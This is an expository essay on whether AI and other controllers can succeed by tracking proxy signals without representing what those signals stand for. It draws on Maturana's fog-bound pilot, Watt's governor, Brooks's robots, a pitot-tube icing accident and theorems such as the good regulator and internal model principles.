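# Whether an AI system can succeed at real-world tasks through proxy indicators without representing what they mean

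## What the question asks

An AI system acts on the signals it receives. A program that repairs software receives error messages and test results, and one that steers a drone receives numbers from sensors. The people who set the task care about working software or the drone's actual position, and the signals matter to them only because they vary with those things. So a system can do well by keeping certain signals at the right values. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such success also requires an internal representation of what the signals are about, and about what evidence could settle this for a given system.

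### A pilot in fog

In *Biology of Language*, the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana (1978) imagined a pilot landing in fog so heavy that he sees nothing outside. He can only work the controls so that his instrument readings follow a certain path. When he climbs out, his wife and friends embrace him and praise the landing. Confused, he asks, "Flight? Landing? What do you mean?", because he has only produced a sequence of readings. In an earlier version, in *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) set the flight in complete darkness and had the pilot think that he had merely kept the readings within certain limits.

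Maturana meant this to describe nervous systems in general. On his account, a nervous system is a closed network in which changes in neural activity lead only to further changes in neural activity. Outside events can trigger a change, but the network's structure determines which change occurs. He concluded that no information or instruction enters from outside, and that a brain by itself cannot tell perception from hallucination. The terms "flight" and "landing" belong to an observer's description, made with both the plane and the air in view. "Representation" also belongs to an observer's description. Maturana wrote that describing learning as the acquisition of a representation of the environment is "merely metaphorical".

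Even if outside events only trigger a system's responses, the system may still carry information about those events. A thermometer's structure determines how far its mercury rises on a warm day, yet the mercury's height still varies with the temperature in a way that a person or mechanism can use. Other systems whose structure determines their responses may also have states that track things outside them.

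Maturana held that the pilot's sequence of readings amounts to a flight only if the structure of the plane matches the structure of its surroundings, so he did not think the pilot's success was luck. Without that match there is no flight, even if everything inside the plane goes exactly as before. In a flight simulator, for example, the pilot can make the same movements and see the same readings without flying. Success is therefore a relation between a system and its surroundings, and nobody can establish it by examining the system alone. *Distinguishing the Observer*, a sympathetic interpretation, goes further and asks for an explanation of why our concepts work that does not assume they share the structure of the world, since no one could demonstrate that they do. Maturana was less strict. He called the two structures homomorphic, which means that relations in one correspond to relations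 in the other, though he wrote this as an observer looking at both.

An obvious objection to the story is that real instrument pilots are nothing like this. They know that the altimeter works from air pressure and that the airspeed indicator can ice up. They compare the dials with one another and distrust the one that does not fit. Maturana could answer that pilots learn all this outside the cockpit, from teachers and on clear days, whereas a brain never steps outside itself. But a pilot can compare dials without seeing outside, given several dials and some expectation of how they should move together if the plane is really descending. A controller that receives only readings may therefore still have a model of more than the readings.

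Maturana described a case in which he was willing to speak of representation. Two teams of thirteen workers each build a house. The first team has a leader and a book of plans, with the layout of walls and pipes and views of the finished building. Each member of the second team gets a copy of a different book, which has no mention of a house, a pipe or a window, only instructions for what a worker should do in each position and in each relation to his surroundings. Both teams build the same house. Maturana said that the first book represents the house, while the second codes only a process. He likened genes and nervous systems to the second book, but his example allows for both kinds of builder, and one cannot tell from the finished house which kind built it.

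### The terms

An *indicator* is a signal that varies with some state of the world. The pilot's altimeter needle is an indicator because it moves with the outside air pressure, which falls with height. The *target* is the state of the world that the task is about, here the plane's real height above the runway. An indicator does not always match its target. If the weather changes and the pilot does not reset the altimeter, the needle can show the intended height while the plane is a hundred feet too low. An indicator becomes a *proxy* when someone or something uses it in place of its target, as the pilot does when he levels off because the needle has reached a mark.

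The *controller* is whatever turns readings into actions. In the story it is a man, but it could also be an autopilot or a trained neural network. We have to specify what counts as part of the controller, because a pilot with a talking co-pilot is a different controller from a pilot alone. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of what it could mean for an AI system to understand something, distinguishes a trained system alone from the same system with tools or a helpful human attached, and the larger unit may understand something that none of its parts does.

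A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour because it stands for that thing, and can be wrong about it. Suppose a pilot slows his descent because he believes he is two hundred feet above the runway. His belief could be false, for example because he set the altimeter to yesterday's pressure. The *content* of a representation is what it is about and how it represents those things. The pilot's belief is about the plane and the runway, and it represents the plane as two hundred feet above the runway.

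Maturana would reject this definition because it allows for error. He held that a system such as a nervous system always operates perfectly, because its structure alone determines what it does, and that a mistake exists only for an observer who expected something different. But a pilot who notices that two instruments disagree and revises his belief about his altitude has found a mistake without help from an outside observer. Maturana could call the revision another change of state. That is true, but it is equally true of anything a pilot might do, so it doesn't distinguish a pilot who corrects his mistake from one who crashes.

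*Reference* is the relation between a word or internal symbol and the thing it picks out. When the pilot thinks "the runway", the thought picks out a particular strip of tarmac. *Grounding* is whatever connects a system's symbols to things outside it, so that their meaning does not depend on an outside interpreter. The letters "ALT" on a dial mean height to people who have learned the abbreviation. A pilot who has watched the ground drop away while the needle climbed has his own connection between the dial and height. Chen and colleagues give the contrasting case of an image classifier that sorts a photograph into "class 949". One can find out that this class is strawberries by looking at the pictures used in training and what the people who labelled them had in mind. How much that history contributes to what the system itself represents is disputed.

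*Competence* is the underlying ability that a performance is taken to show. One smooth touchdown is a performance, but the airline wants to know whether the pilot has the ability to land. Circumstances such as calm air or a faulty seat can make a pilot look better or worse than they are.

### Three claims about what is inside

People who doubt that a system "really knows what it is doing" may mean one of two things. They may mean that it has no model at all, like a pilot who follows rules linking instrument readings to movements of the controls (lower the nose when the needle is above the mark) and has no expectation about what will follow. Or they may mean that it has only a *model of the readings*. A pilot with such a model can predict how the needles will move after each movement of the controls, and so can plan a sequence of readings in advance, but the needles stand for nothing to him.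 Someone who rejects both doubts holds that the system has a *model of the target*, which in the pilot's case is internal structure that tracks and predicts the plane's height and speed.

The differences show when an instrument fails. Suppose ice seals the small opening through which the altimeter samples the outside air, so the needle stays put whatever the plane does. During a descent, the pilot who has only rules sees the needle above the mark and pushes the nose down, then sees it still above the mark and pushes again. The pilot with a model of the readings expected the needle to fall and notices that it hasn't. He may even learn that the dial no longer responds, but he has no view about where the plane is because his model doesn't include the plane. The pilot with a model of the target estimates that the plane must have lost several hundred feet after a minute of descent at this speed.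 He concludes that the dial is broken and levels off, relying on his estimate instead of the reading.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a model of the readings from a model of the target. The simplest way to predict all the dials in a cockpit is often to track one hidden quantity that moves them together. If that quantity rises and falls with the plane's height, it could be called either a summary of the dials or a representation of height. Changing an instrument would give some evidence for one description over the other. If the pressure altimeter were replaced with one that bounces radio waves off the ground, a pilot who had been tracking height would only have to learn the new dial, while a pilot who knew only how the old needles behaved would have to start again.

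AI researchers often use the phrase *world model* when discussing this question. Chen and colleagues quote a definition by Yildirim and Paul, for whom world models are "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of entities, relations and processes in the real world. That is close to a model of the target. But researchers also use the phrase more loosely for anything that predicts well, which includes a model of the readings. Two researchers can therefore accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether the system has a world model. Yildirim and Paul's definition also requires that the representations affect behavior. A pilot may be able to recite how an altimeter works and still fly by rote, in which case that knowledge does not explain the landing.

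### Narrow and general success

"Success" can be narrow or general. A controller has *narrow* success when it does one task under stable conditions. It has *general* success when it can pursue many different goals, carry out long sequences of steps, and cope when conditions change. Machine learning researchers call a change in conditions between training and later use a *distribution shift*.

Maturana's pilot has narrow success because he makes only one flight. In the 1978 version, he follows a path of readings he is given. Somebody must have worked out that this path ends on a runway, and that person needed to know about the runway. The 1970 version is more demanding because it allows the readings themselves to specify the path during the flight, but it too covers a single flight. If the same pilot had to divert to another airfield with one engine out, he would need either a ready-made path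 for that or a way of making one. A list of ready-made paths grows very long as the goals and possible mishaps multiply. This is an informal argument for expecting controllers with general success to contain models, and mathematicians have tried to turn it into theorems.

Chen and colleagues use two imaginary programs to show how narrow success can mislead. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances, while EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%, because the measurements reflect air resistance and the formula ignores it. But when a time is missing from the table, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION can still compute one. LOOK-UP scored higher even though nothing in it would carry over to a new case, and a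 test limited to times in the table could not reveal this.

### Consciousness

Whether the controller has experiences is a separate question. A representation, as defined here, depends on what an internal state stands for and what it does. An autopilot could keep an estimate of its height, correct it against several instruments and steer by it, whether or not the autopilot experiences anything. A person who is dreaming can also have a vivid experience of landing a plane when there is no plane.

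Some philosophers hold that full understanding takes experience. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions. He may seem to lack understanding partly because Chinese doesn't feel to him the way it feels to a speaker. Chen and colleagues treat experience as a further requirement that one may add to an account of understanding, and note that there is no widely accepted way to measure it. They also suggest that experience might matter only as a cause of understanding. Perhaps one has to feel love to form an adequate model of it, but the understanding lies in the model. Either way, one can investigate what a system represents without first settling whether it feels anything.

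### What hangs on the answer

The answer affects how far to trust a system in conditions where nobody has tried it. If a controller tracks only its indicators, its record is good evidence that it will work where they remain correlated with the target, but poor evidence elsewhere. If it tracks the target, it has some means of detecting a wrong reading, though its model of the target may be false or it may fail to use the model.

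The answer also affects what a good score proves. Maturana wrote that "to know is to be able to operate adequately", and for anyone who agrees, sufficiently broad success is knowledge. Others treat success as evidence of something inside the system, and think other evidence could outweigh it. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI psychiatrist authorized to prescribe drugs for anxiety. Two people could agree on every test result, and on everything found inside the system, and still disagree about whether it understands anxiety well enough to be allowed to prescribe.

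## Controllers that succeed on one signal

Some very reliable devices, such as room thermostats, respond to a single signal and contain no description of the thing they control. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and its thermometer reads 17 °C. The controller subtracts the reading from the set value, gets three degrees, and opens the radiator valve a little. When the reading rises to 18 °C, the controller subtracts again and opens the valve a little more. If the reading rises past 20 °C, the difference becomes negative and the valve starts to close. Engineers call this cycle of reading, comparison and correction a *feedback loop*.

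The loop can keep a room at 20 degrees all winter, although it has no data on the size of the room, the thickness of the walls or the weather outside. When someone opens a window, the sun goes in or guests leave, the reading falls and the valve opens. The controller does not have to distinguish these causes, because each lowers the temperature, and therefore the reading, and more heat is the right response every time. A heating system without a thermometer would need much more information, because someone would have to work out in advance how much heat the room would lose.

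For this to work, more heat must raise the reading. If an installer connects the valve backwards, it closes when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The reading must also follow the room's temperature. Suppose the thermometer reads *r* = *T* + *e*, where *T* is the room's temperature and *e* is the thermometer's error. The controller adjusts the valve until *r* equals the set value *s*, so the room settles at *T* = *s* − *e*. If the thermostat is set to 20 and a nearby lamp warms it by four degrees, the room settles at 16 while the thermometer shows 20. The controller can correct for anything that changes *T*, because that also changes *r*, but it cannot correct *e*, because it responds to a reading of 20 in the same way whether or not the lamp contributed to it. Making the controller more sensitive would not remove this error, because it would only hold the room closer to 16.

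The thermostat therefore succeeds partly because the room has no lamp close enough to warm its sensor, perhaps because the installer chose a suitable wall. Maturana's pilot, who only keeps his dial readings on a certain path, similarly depends on someone else having connected the dials properly.

### Watt's governor

The best-known feedback device in this debate is the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s, adapting a mechanism from windmills. A steam engine speeds up or slows down as the fire changes and as workers connect or disconnect machines. Watt geared an upright spindle to the engine's flywheel and hung two arms from it, each with a metal ball at the end. When the flywheel turns faster, the arms swing outwards and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the flywheel turns too slowly, the arms drop and the valve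 opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder, in *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995), compared Watt's governor with one that a programmer might design. The programmer's version measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed and how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. Watt's governor has none of these steps. It doesn't even have a separate quantity for the desired speed, which follows from the length of the arms and the setting of the linkage.

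Van Gelder described the movement of the arms with an equation:

*d*²*θ*/*dt*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *k* *dθ*/*dt*

Here *θ* is the angle of the arms from the vertical, *ω* the engine's speed, *n* the gearing between engine and spindle, *l* the length of the arms, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *k* a constant for friction. The spinning drives the arms outwards, gravity pulls them back, and friction makes their swinging die down. At a constant engine speed the arms settle where the outward and inward terms cancel, at cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*(*nω*)²). With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 52 degrees when the spindle turns 54 times a minute, 60 degrees at 60 turns and 66 degrees at 66 turns. Each steady speed has its own angle, so the linkage only has to narrow the valve opening as the angle increases.

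Van Gelder thought that the angle does not represent the engine's speed, and he offered the governor as an example of how a mind might work without representations. William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle does represent the speed.

Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of Watt's governor never mention representations. Bechtel answered that these explanations rely on a representation without using the word. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added arms that turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can use. Anyone who wants to understand the governor has to learn that the angle registers the speed.

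Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed alone does not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agreed, and said that a representation also needs something that uses it. The valve mechanism uses the angle to regulate the speed, and Watt designed it to do so. The engine's noise may also rise and fall with its speed, but nothing in the governor uses the noise.

Van Gelder also argued that the angle of the governor's arms correlates poorly with the engine's speed. The arms take time to move, so they lag behind while the engine speeds up, even though they are already moving the valve. Bechtel did not think the lag mattered, because anyone who believes in representations accepts that they can be late and partly wrong but still represent their objects.

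Van Gelder said his deepest reason for denying that the governor's arm angle represents the engine's speed was that the two continuously determine each other, a relationship "much more subtle and complex" than representation. But Bechtel pointed out that two things can affect each other while one stands in for the other. In a thermostat, the room's temperature affects the reading and the reading affects the room's temperature, and nobody concludes that the thermometer fails to register how warm the room is.

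On Bechtel's account, the arms have the function of registering the flywheel's speed, so they can also misrepresent it. Suppose a belt drives the spindle and the belt slips. The arms drop, as they would if the engine had slowed down, and the valve opens while the engine is already racing. The governor cannot detect the error, because it has no second source of information about the speed and no part of it predicts what the arms or the engine will do next. Bechtel described the governor's representations as very low-level. One can agree with him that the angle of the arms represents speed and still hold that the governor has no model of its readings or of the engine.

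Baltieri and colleagues (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, described the governor as if it did have a model. In their equations, it has a model of a steam engine and acts to reduce the errors in its predictions. They suggested that this model exists only in an observer's description, and warned that virtually any system can be described this way. This is a reason for caution about proofs that successful controllers must contain models, such as the good regulator theorem, because "contain" could mean only that an observer can describe the controller as having a model.

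### Brooks's robots

A governor does only one thing, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that many simple controllers, each tuned to its own signals, could together produce much of what we call intelligent behaviour. *Intelligence without representation* (1991) describes robots that move around a room without building a model of it. Most robots of the time built a model from camera images and planned a route through it before moving. Brooks's advice was to "use the world as its own model". One of his robots, Allen, had three layers of control running at once. The lowest made it stop or turn away when its sonar detected something close. The second made it wander by choosing a new random direction about every ten seconds, and the third steered it towards distant parts of the room. If someone moved a chair into Allen's way, the sonar would detect it, and there was no map to correct.

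In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, David Kirsh (1991) explained how such a machine can seem to choose between goals. He imagined an artificial insect that feeds on sugar and has slow but wily predators. It has separate controllers for feeding, wandering, stopping short of obstacles and running away, and fixed connections determine which controller overrides the others. When something looms, the signal for stopping short blocks the rest. An onlooker might think the insect is weighing food against danger, but nothing in it predicts the result of feeding or fleeing. Similarly, a robot that collects drink cans might move its hand whenever the camera image stops shifting and a streak of red appears.

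Brooks opposed the assumption that a robot needs an objective model of the world, in which it identifies separate objects and tracks them over time. He did not mean that his robots have no representations at all, although his paper's title suggests this. *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), a historical survey with the same title, quotes his later complaint that critics often read him this way. Kirsh noted that the robots are full of wires whose signals vary with edges and other features of their surroundings. If that is enough for representation, Brooks accepted representations too. Kirsh therefore preferred to argue about *concepts*. A creature with the concept "red" can recognise what red apples and red paint have in common, and can consider whether some other thing might be red.

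Kirsh granted that creatures can do a surprising amount without concepts. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can decide where a piece goes by looking at its corners and trying it in the gap. A correctly placed piece never blocks a later one, so there is no need to plan ahead, and the difficulty is mostly perceptual. Brooks, as Kirsh understood him, claimed that 97% of human activity is free of concepts in this way.

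But the method works only when the right cues are available. Kirsh gave the example of a robot that has to go through doors. Its designer may discover that a top right corner and a bottom left corner, suitably placed, appear together whenever there is a door and never otherwise. The robot can then look for the two corners and ignore everything else about doors. This works as long as the robot stays upright and no new kind of door is installed. The thermostat also depended on the absence of a lamp. In both cases a person found a link between indicator and target, and the controller relies on that link without representing it. Kirsh thought finding such indicators was one of the hardest problems for the designers of these robots, and the robots do not solve it themselves.

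Kirsh also listed tasks that can't be done from present cues alone, such as predicting what other people or animals will do, avoiding dangers beyond the range of the senses, and adapting someone else's advice to one's own position. A person wrapping a parcel has to work out how much paper to use before cutting it. Someone making tea for visitors has to bring enough cups for everyone and stack them so that they don't fall on the way to the parlour. Kirsh suggested that simple controllers may do well at pouring and stirring, but that the number of cups depends on facts that can't be sensed from the teapot or the spoon.

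In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called two kinds of problem "representation-hungry". Neither kind gives a feedback loop a signal to measure. In the first, the target is absent, does not exist or is only hypothetical, as when someone plans next year's holiday or wonders what would have happened if she had taken the earlier train. In the second, the target is present but abstract, so its instances have no physical feature in common. A banknote, a violin and a hard disk may all be valuable, but a sensor could not pick out valuable things by colour, shape or sound.

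People can sometimes provide a simple indicator of an abstract property. If a shopkeeper puts a price tag on everything, a robot can separate the valuable goods from the cheap ones by reading numbers. It needs no representation of value as long as the tags are right, but its success is partly the shopkeeper's work. So whether a problem is representation-hungry depends partly on what people have already done to the surroundings.

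When nobody has done this, the controller must carry some information that its current readings lack. Kirsh acknowledged that even simple circuits can do this to some extent, because their internal states can encode a simple future. He thought they would become unreliable when the future branches in complicated ways and different possibilities call for different actions. This is a good argument against the view that complex behaviour needs no model, but it does not show that the model has to be about the target. A can-collecting robot might learn which camera images and gripper pressures follow each movement, and use that knowledge to plan several steps ahead, with a model that covers only images and pressures.

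Müller (2007) was more hopeful about Brooks's programme in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* He found it promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones, provided that we stop thinking of an agent as a central processor of representations. But Kirsh's problem remains without a central processor, because information about next year's holiday or the number of guests must still be somewhere in the system, even if spread over many parts, to affect what the system does now.

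### A blocked tube

An aircraft's airspeed indicator shows what happens to a controller when the link between indicator and target breaks. A small tube, called a pitot tube, points forward and catches the oncoming air. The pressure in it, the total pressure *p*ₜ, is higher than the static pressure *p*ₛ of the surrounding air, which the plane samples through holes in its side. The faster the plane flies, the larger the difference. The instrument converts the difference into a speed:

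*v* = √(2(*p*ₜ − *p*ₛ)/*ρ*)

*ρ* is the air density, which is set at 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre in the instrument's calibration, the standard value at sea level. For a plane flying at 100 metres per second near sea level, the pressure difference is 6,125 pascals.

If ice closes both the front of the tube and its drain hole, the total pressure inside stays constant. If the plane then climbs 300 metres at a steady 100 metres per second, the static pressure falls by about 1.225 × 9.81 × 300, or 3,600 pascals. The difference between total and static pressure grows to roughly 9,730 pascals, and the indicator shows √(2 × 9,730/1.225), or about 126 metres per second.

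The instrument now responds only to height. A controller that uses the throttle to hold the reading at 100, while another system keeps the plane level, will reduce the thrust. The plane slows, but the reading stays at 126, so the controller keeps reducing the thrust until the plane is too slow for its wings to hold it up and it stalls. A controller that slows the plane by raising the nose does even worse. The plane climbs, the static pressure falls further, and the reading rises. After another hundred metres it is above 130, and the controller raises the nose again. Each correction increases the discrepancy it should remove, as with the thermostat valve that the installer connected backwards.

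A controller with information about how the instrument works could detect the fault. It could change the thrust while staying level and check whether the reading changes. It could also compare the rise in the reading with the rise that trapped pressure would produce during the climb. Or it could estimate the speed from the plane's weight, engine power and nose angle. Pilots have tables of power and nose-angle settings for flying without a reliable airspeed indicator.

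A model of the readings would be enough to detect that something was wrong, as with the stuck altimeter, because the airspeed reading normally falls when the nose goes up and the power stays the same. But a controller that had learned its model on flights with working instruments would have no experience of a blocked tube. If the plane then descends to the height at which the tube froze, the reading returns to 100 whatever the plane's actual speed, and the dials may appear to agree again. Someone who understands how the tube works can predict this false recovery without having seen one.

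The crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 6231 lost control in much this way. The Boeing 727 left New York for Buffalo on 1 December 1974 with three crew members and no passengers. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, the crew had not turned on the heaters that keep ice out of the pitot tubes, and the tubes froze during the climb. The indicated speed rose, and the crew raised the nose to reduce it. When the stall warning shook the control column, they mistook the shaking for the buffeting that occurs near the speed of sound and kept the nose high. The plane stalled at about 24,800 feet while the airspeed indicator showed more than 400 knots, and it hit the ground less than two minutes later, killing all three men.

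The crew were trained pilots, so they had a model of how the plane behaves. They also had an artificial horizon, which shows how steeply the nose is pointing up and does not depend on the pitot tubes. But they trusted the airspeed dial and used what they knew about fast flight to explain away the stall warning.

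## Theorems on when success requires a model

A thermostat doesn't need a description of the room because the same correction always works. That isn't true of a controller with many goals or changing surroundings, and since 1970 engineers and computer scientists have tried to prove that such a controller must contain a model. Their theorems use different definitions of success and of "model". One definition of "model" is so weak that it includes passive objects such as a doorstop.

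### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a system in some state *S*, a regulator that takes an action *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. They called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of the possible outcomes. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as probability spreads over more outcomes.

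Suppose the system is in one of two states, equally often. In one state, the regulator always brings about outcome A. In the other, it tosses a coin to choose between an action that leads to A and one that leads to B. Outcome A then happens 75% of the time, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always brought about A in both states, the entropy would be zero. In general, a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state can lower the entropy by always choosing actions that lead to whichever outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore takes only actions that lead to a single outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator always picks the same one.

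The system's state then determines the regulator's action, and in this sense the regulator is a model of the system. Conant and Ashby drew the bold corollary that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out, and a regulator that just copied the state into its output would count as a model. Wentworth showed that the proof also works if the regulator receives only some data from which it could work out the state. Even then, the theorem establishes only that the regulator behaves as if it first estimated the state and then acted on the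 estimate. A real regulator could get from the data to the same action in some other way. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, also found the original claims misleading, and another critic, in *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, called the main theorem correct but trivial. The theorem also defines success as low entropy, which is odd because a heating system that held a room at exactly 5 °C all winter would have zero entropy and so count as a perfect success.

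Wentworth's own version adds a memory. For example, suppose a robot sees the sky and a barometer in the morning. In the afternoon, when it can no longer see either, someone offers it a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price *t* between 0 and 1. The best policy is to buy whenever the probability of rain is higher than *t*. If one morning's evidence makes rain 60% likely and another's makes it 70% likely, the robot should buy at a price of 0.65 only after the second, so its memory must distinguish the two mornings. It doesn't need to distinguish mornings that looked different but both made rain 60% likely, because the best choice is the same for both at every price. The smallest memory that allows the best choice at every price therefore stores only the probability of rain.

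Wentworth proved that a regulator must store a whole probability distribution over the system's states if it decides optimally, has to store information it receives before the decision, stores as little as possible, and can face enough different problems depending on what it learns later. This is a much better reason to speak of a model. But a robot with plenty of memory could store a photograph of the sky and do the calculation in the afternoon, and a robot that only needs to bet fairly well could store "likely" or "unlikely". The proof also doesn't specify what the system *S* is, so it could be rain or tomorrow's reading on a rain gauge.

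Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, wanted a theorem that covers every successful regulator, including one that senses only part of its environment. They called an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable pairs, each combining a state of the agent with a state of its environment, that the two never leave once they are in it. For each state of the agent, an observer can then list the environment states paired with it in this set, and treat the list as what the agent "believes" about its environment. These beliefs change sensibly, in that when the agent acts and receives a signal, its next list includes every environment state that the old list and the signal allow. The proof is short because updating the lists in this way is equivalent to never leaving the set.

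A doorstop meets this definition too. It has only one state, so its list never changes, and the belief attributed to it is always that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues accepted this and called the doorstop's model trivial, unlike that of a detective who rules out suspects one by one. They also held that the observer imposes the model from outside, although the patterns that make it possible really exist in the system. Baltieri, one of the co-authors, had earlier raised the same worry about Watt's governor. Since every successful regulator has a model in this sense, we have to examine how an agent's internal states change with its surroundings, not just whether it succeeds, to determine whether its model is trivial.

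### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Control engineers have a theorem with a more definite conclusion. The thermostat described earlier keeps opening its valve while the reading is low, so the valve's position is a running total of past errors. Let *e* be the set temperature minus the reading, and *d* the rate at which sun, weather and people warm the room. A simple equation for the error is

*e*″ + *ce*′ + *ke* = −*d*′

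Here a dash marks a rate of change, *c* describes how quickly the room loses heat and *k* how strongly the controller responds. If *d* is constant, the right-hand side is zero and the error dies away, however large *d* is. But if the sun warms and cools the room in a daily cycle, by up to one degree an hour, then with *c* = 0.2 per hour and *k* = 0.5 per hour squared, the temperature keeps swinging by about 0.6 degrees on either side of the set value.

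To remove the swing completely, the controller has to supply heat in a daily rhythm opposite to the sun's. Once it succeeds, the error stays at zero, so the controller receives no signal it could derive that rhythm from. It must produce the rhythm itself, for instance with an oscillator that has a 24-hour period.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the general result for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes and add up, in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). Their controller works from the error and must bring it to zero for every disturbance of a certain class, even if the properties of the controlled system change slightly. They showed that such a controller has to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. For constant disturbances, this process is "stay the same". The thermostat's running total is a copy of that process,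 and so an internal model in Francis and Wonham's sense, because it keeps its value whenever the error is zero.

The principle applies only to perfect cancellation, and most people would accept a swing of 0.6 degrees. The copy also reproduces only the disturbance, and includes nothing about the walls or the size of the room. An oscillator with a 24-hour period would work equally well whether the disturbance came from the sun or from a neighbour who turns on the heating every evening.

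The controller would even compensate for a lamp that warms the thermometer every evening, keeping the reading perfectly steady by letting the room get cold. It contains a model of how the readings would vary if it did nothing, but nothing in the theorem implies that it can distinguish a warm room from a warm thermometer.

### Adapting to changed conditions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem in which this difference matters. A *causal model* specifies which variables influence which others, and so what would happen if someone changed one of them. Statistics on how often things occur together are not enough to determine this. In a house without lamps, for example, warm rooms and high thermometer readings would occur together whether the room's temperature affected the reading or the reading affected the temperature.

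Richens and Everitt considered an agent that makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on some chance variables. The decision does not affect those variables, just as a forecast does not affect the weather. Someone then changes the conditions by intervening on one variable or another, or by intervening only some of the time. The agent is told what changed and has to decide without practising. Richens and Everitt assumed that no single policy is best under all the changes. They proved that if the agent decides optimally under a large enough set of changes, its decisions are enough to work out the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its score. This holds for all such tasks except the rare ones where the numbers happen to cancel exactly. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they are still enough to work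 out an approximate model.

An agent's decisions can reveal a probability. For example, suppose an agent must guess whether a room is warm without seeing the thermometer, and the room is warm with probability *p*. If someone chills the room with probability *q* and otherwise leaves it alone, the probability that it is warm becomes (1 − *q*)*p*. The best guess changes from "warm" to "cold" where this equals one half, so if the agent changes its guess at *q* = 0.375, *p* must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. To find out whether the room's temperature affects the thermometer or the reverse, one can show the agent the reading, tell it that a lamp is heating the thermometer, and see whether it still relies on the reading. An optimal agent doesn't, but it does rely on the reading when someone has heated the room.

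An agent that passes these tests clearly has more than a model of its readings. But it is given a description of each change, and that description already distinguishes the room from the thermometer. The crew of Flight 6231 was not told about the ice. The theorem does not cover an agent that must work out what has changed from its readings alone.

### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. They presented their result as a reply to Brooks. They used "world model" to mean something one could use to simulate the environment. They also rejected the good regulator theorem as evidence, because under that theorem even a policy that takes the same action in every state counts as a model.

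The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a probability *P* that does not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, given enough attempts, and it always sees the current state. A world model is a set of estimates of all the probabilities *P*, with a limit on their error.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each requiring a certain state or action to occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also consist of alternative sequences. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, in a series of steps that all have to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *goal depth* *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent with *failure rate* *δ* has at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance of success on every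 goal up to depth *n*. If the best policy repairs the machine half the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must do so at least 45% of the time.

The theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent can calculate from its choices an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For a transition that happens half the time (*P* = 0.5) and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at goal depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. An agent that fails much more often can reveal as much if it can handle longer goals. With *δ* = 0.9, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 901.

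The proof uses goals that force an either-or choice. Suppose a can-collecting robot grips a can successfully with probability 0.7, and we want to estimate this number without watching it grip anything. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm first and then succeed *at most k* times in its next ten attempts, or raise its right arm first and then succeed *more than k* times. The arm it raises shows which alternative it has chosen. We repeat this for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For *k* = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so the robot should still raise its right arm. For *k* = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, so it should switch to the left. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7.

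Ten attempts correspond to a goal depth of 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals (get into position and grip, then get the required result) and raising the arm is one more. A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place, but only within limits. If *δ* = 0.5, it may choose an alternative half as likely to succeed as the other, so its first switch to the left arm could come at six, seven or eight. With more attempts, this range shrinks as a proportion of the total, so the error falls as goals get longer.

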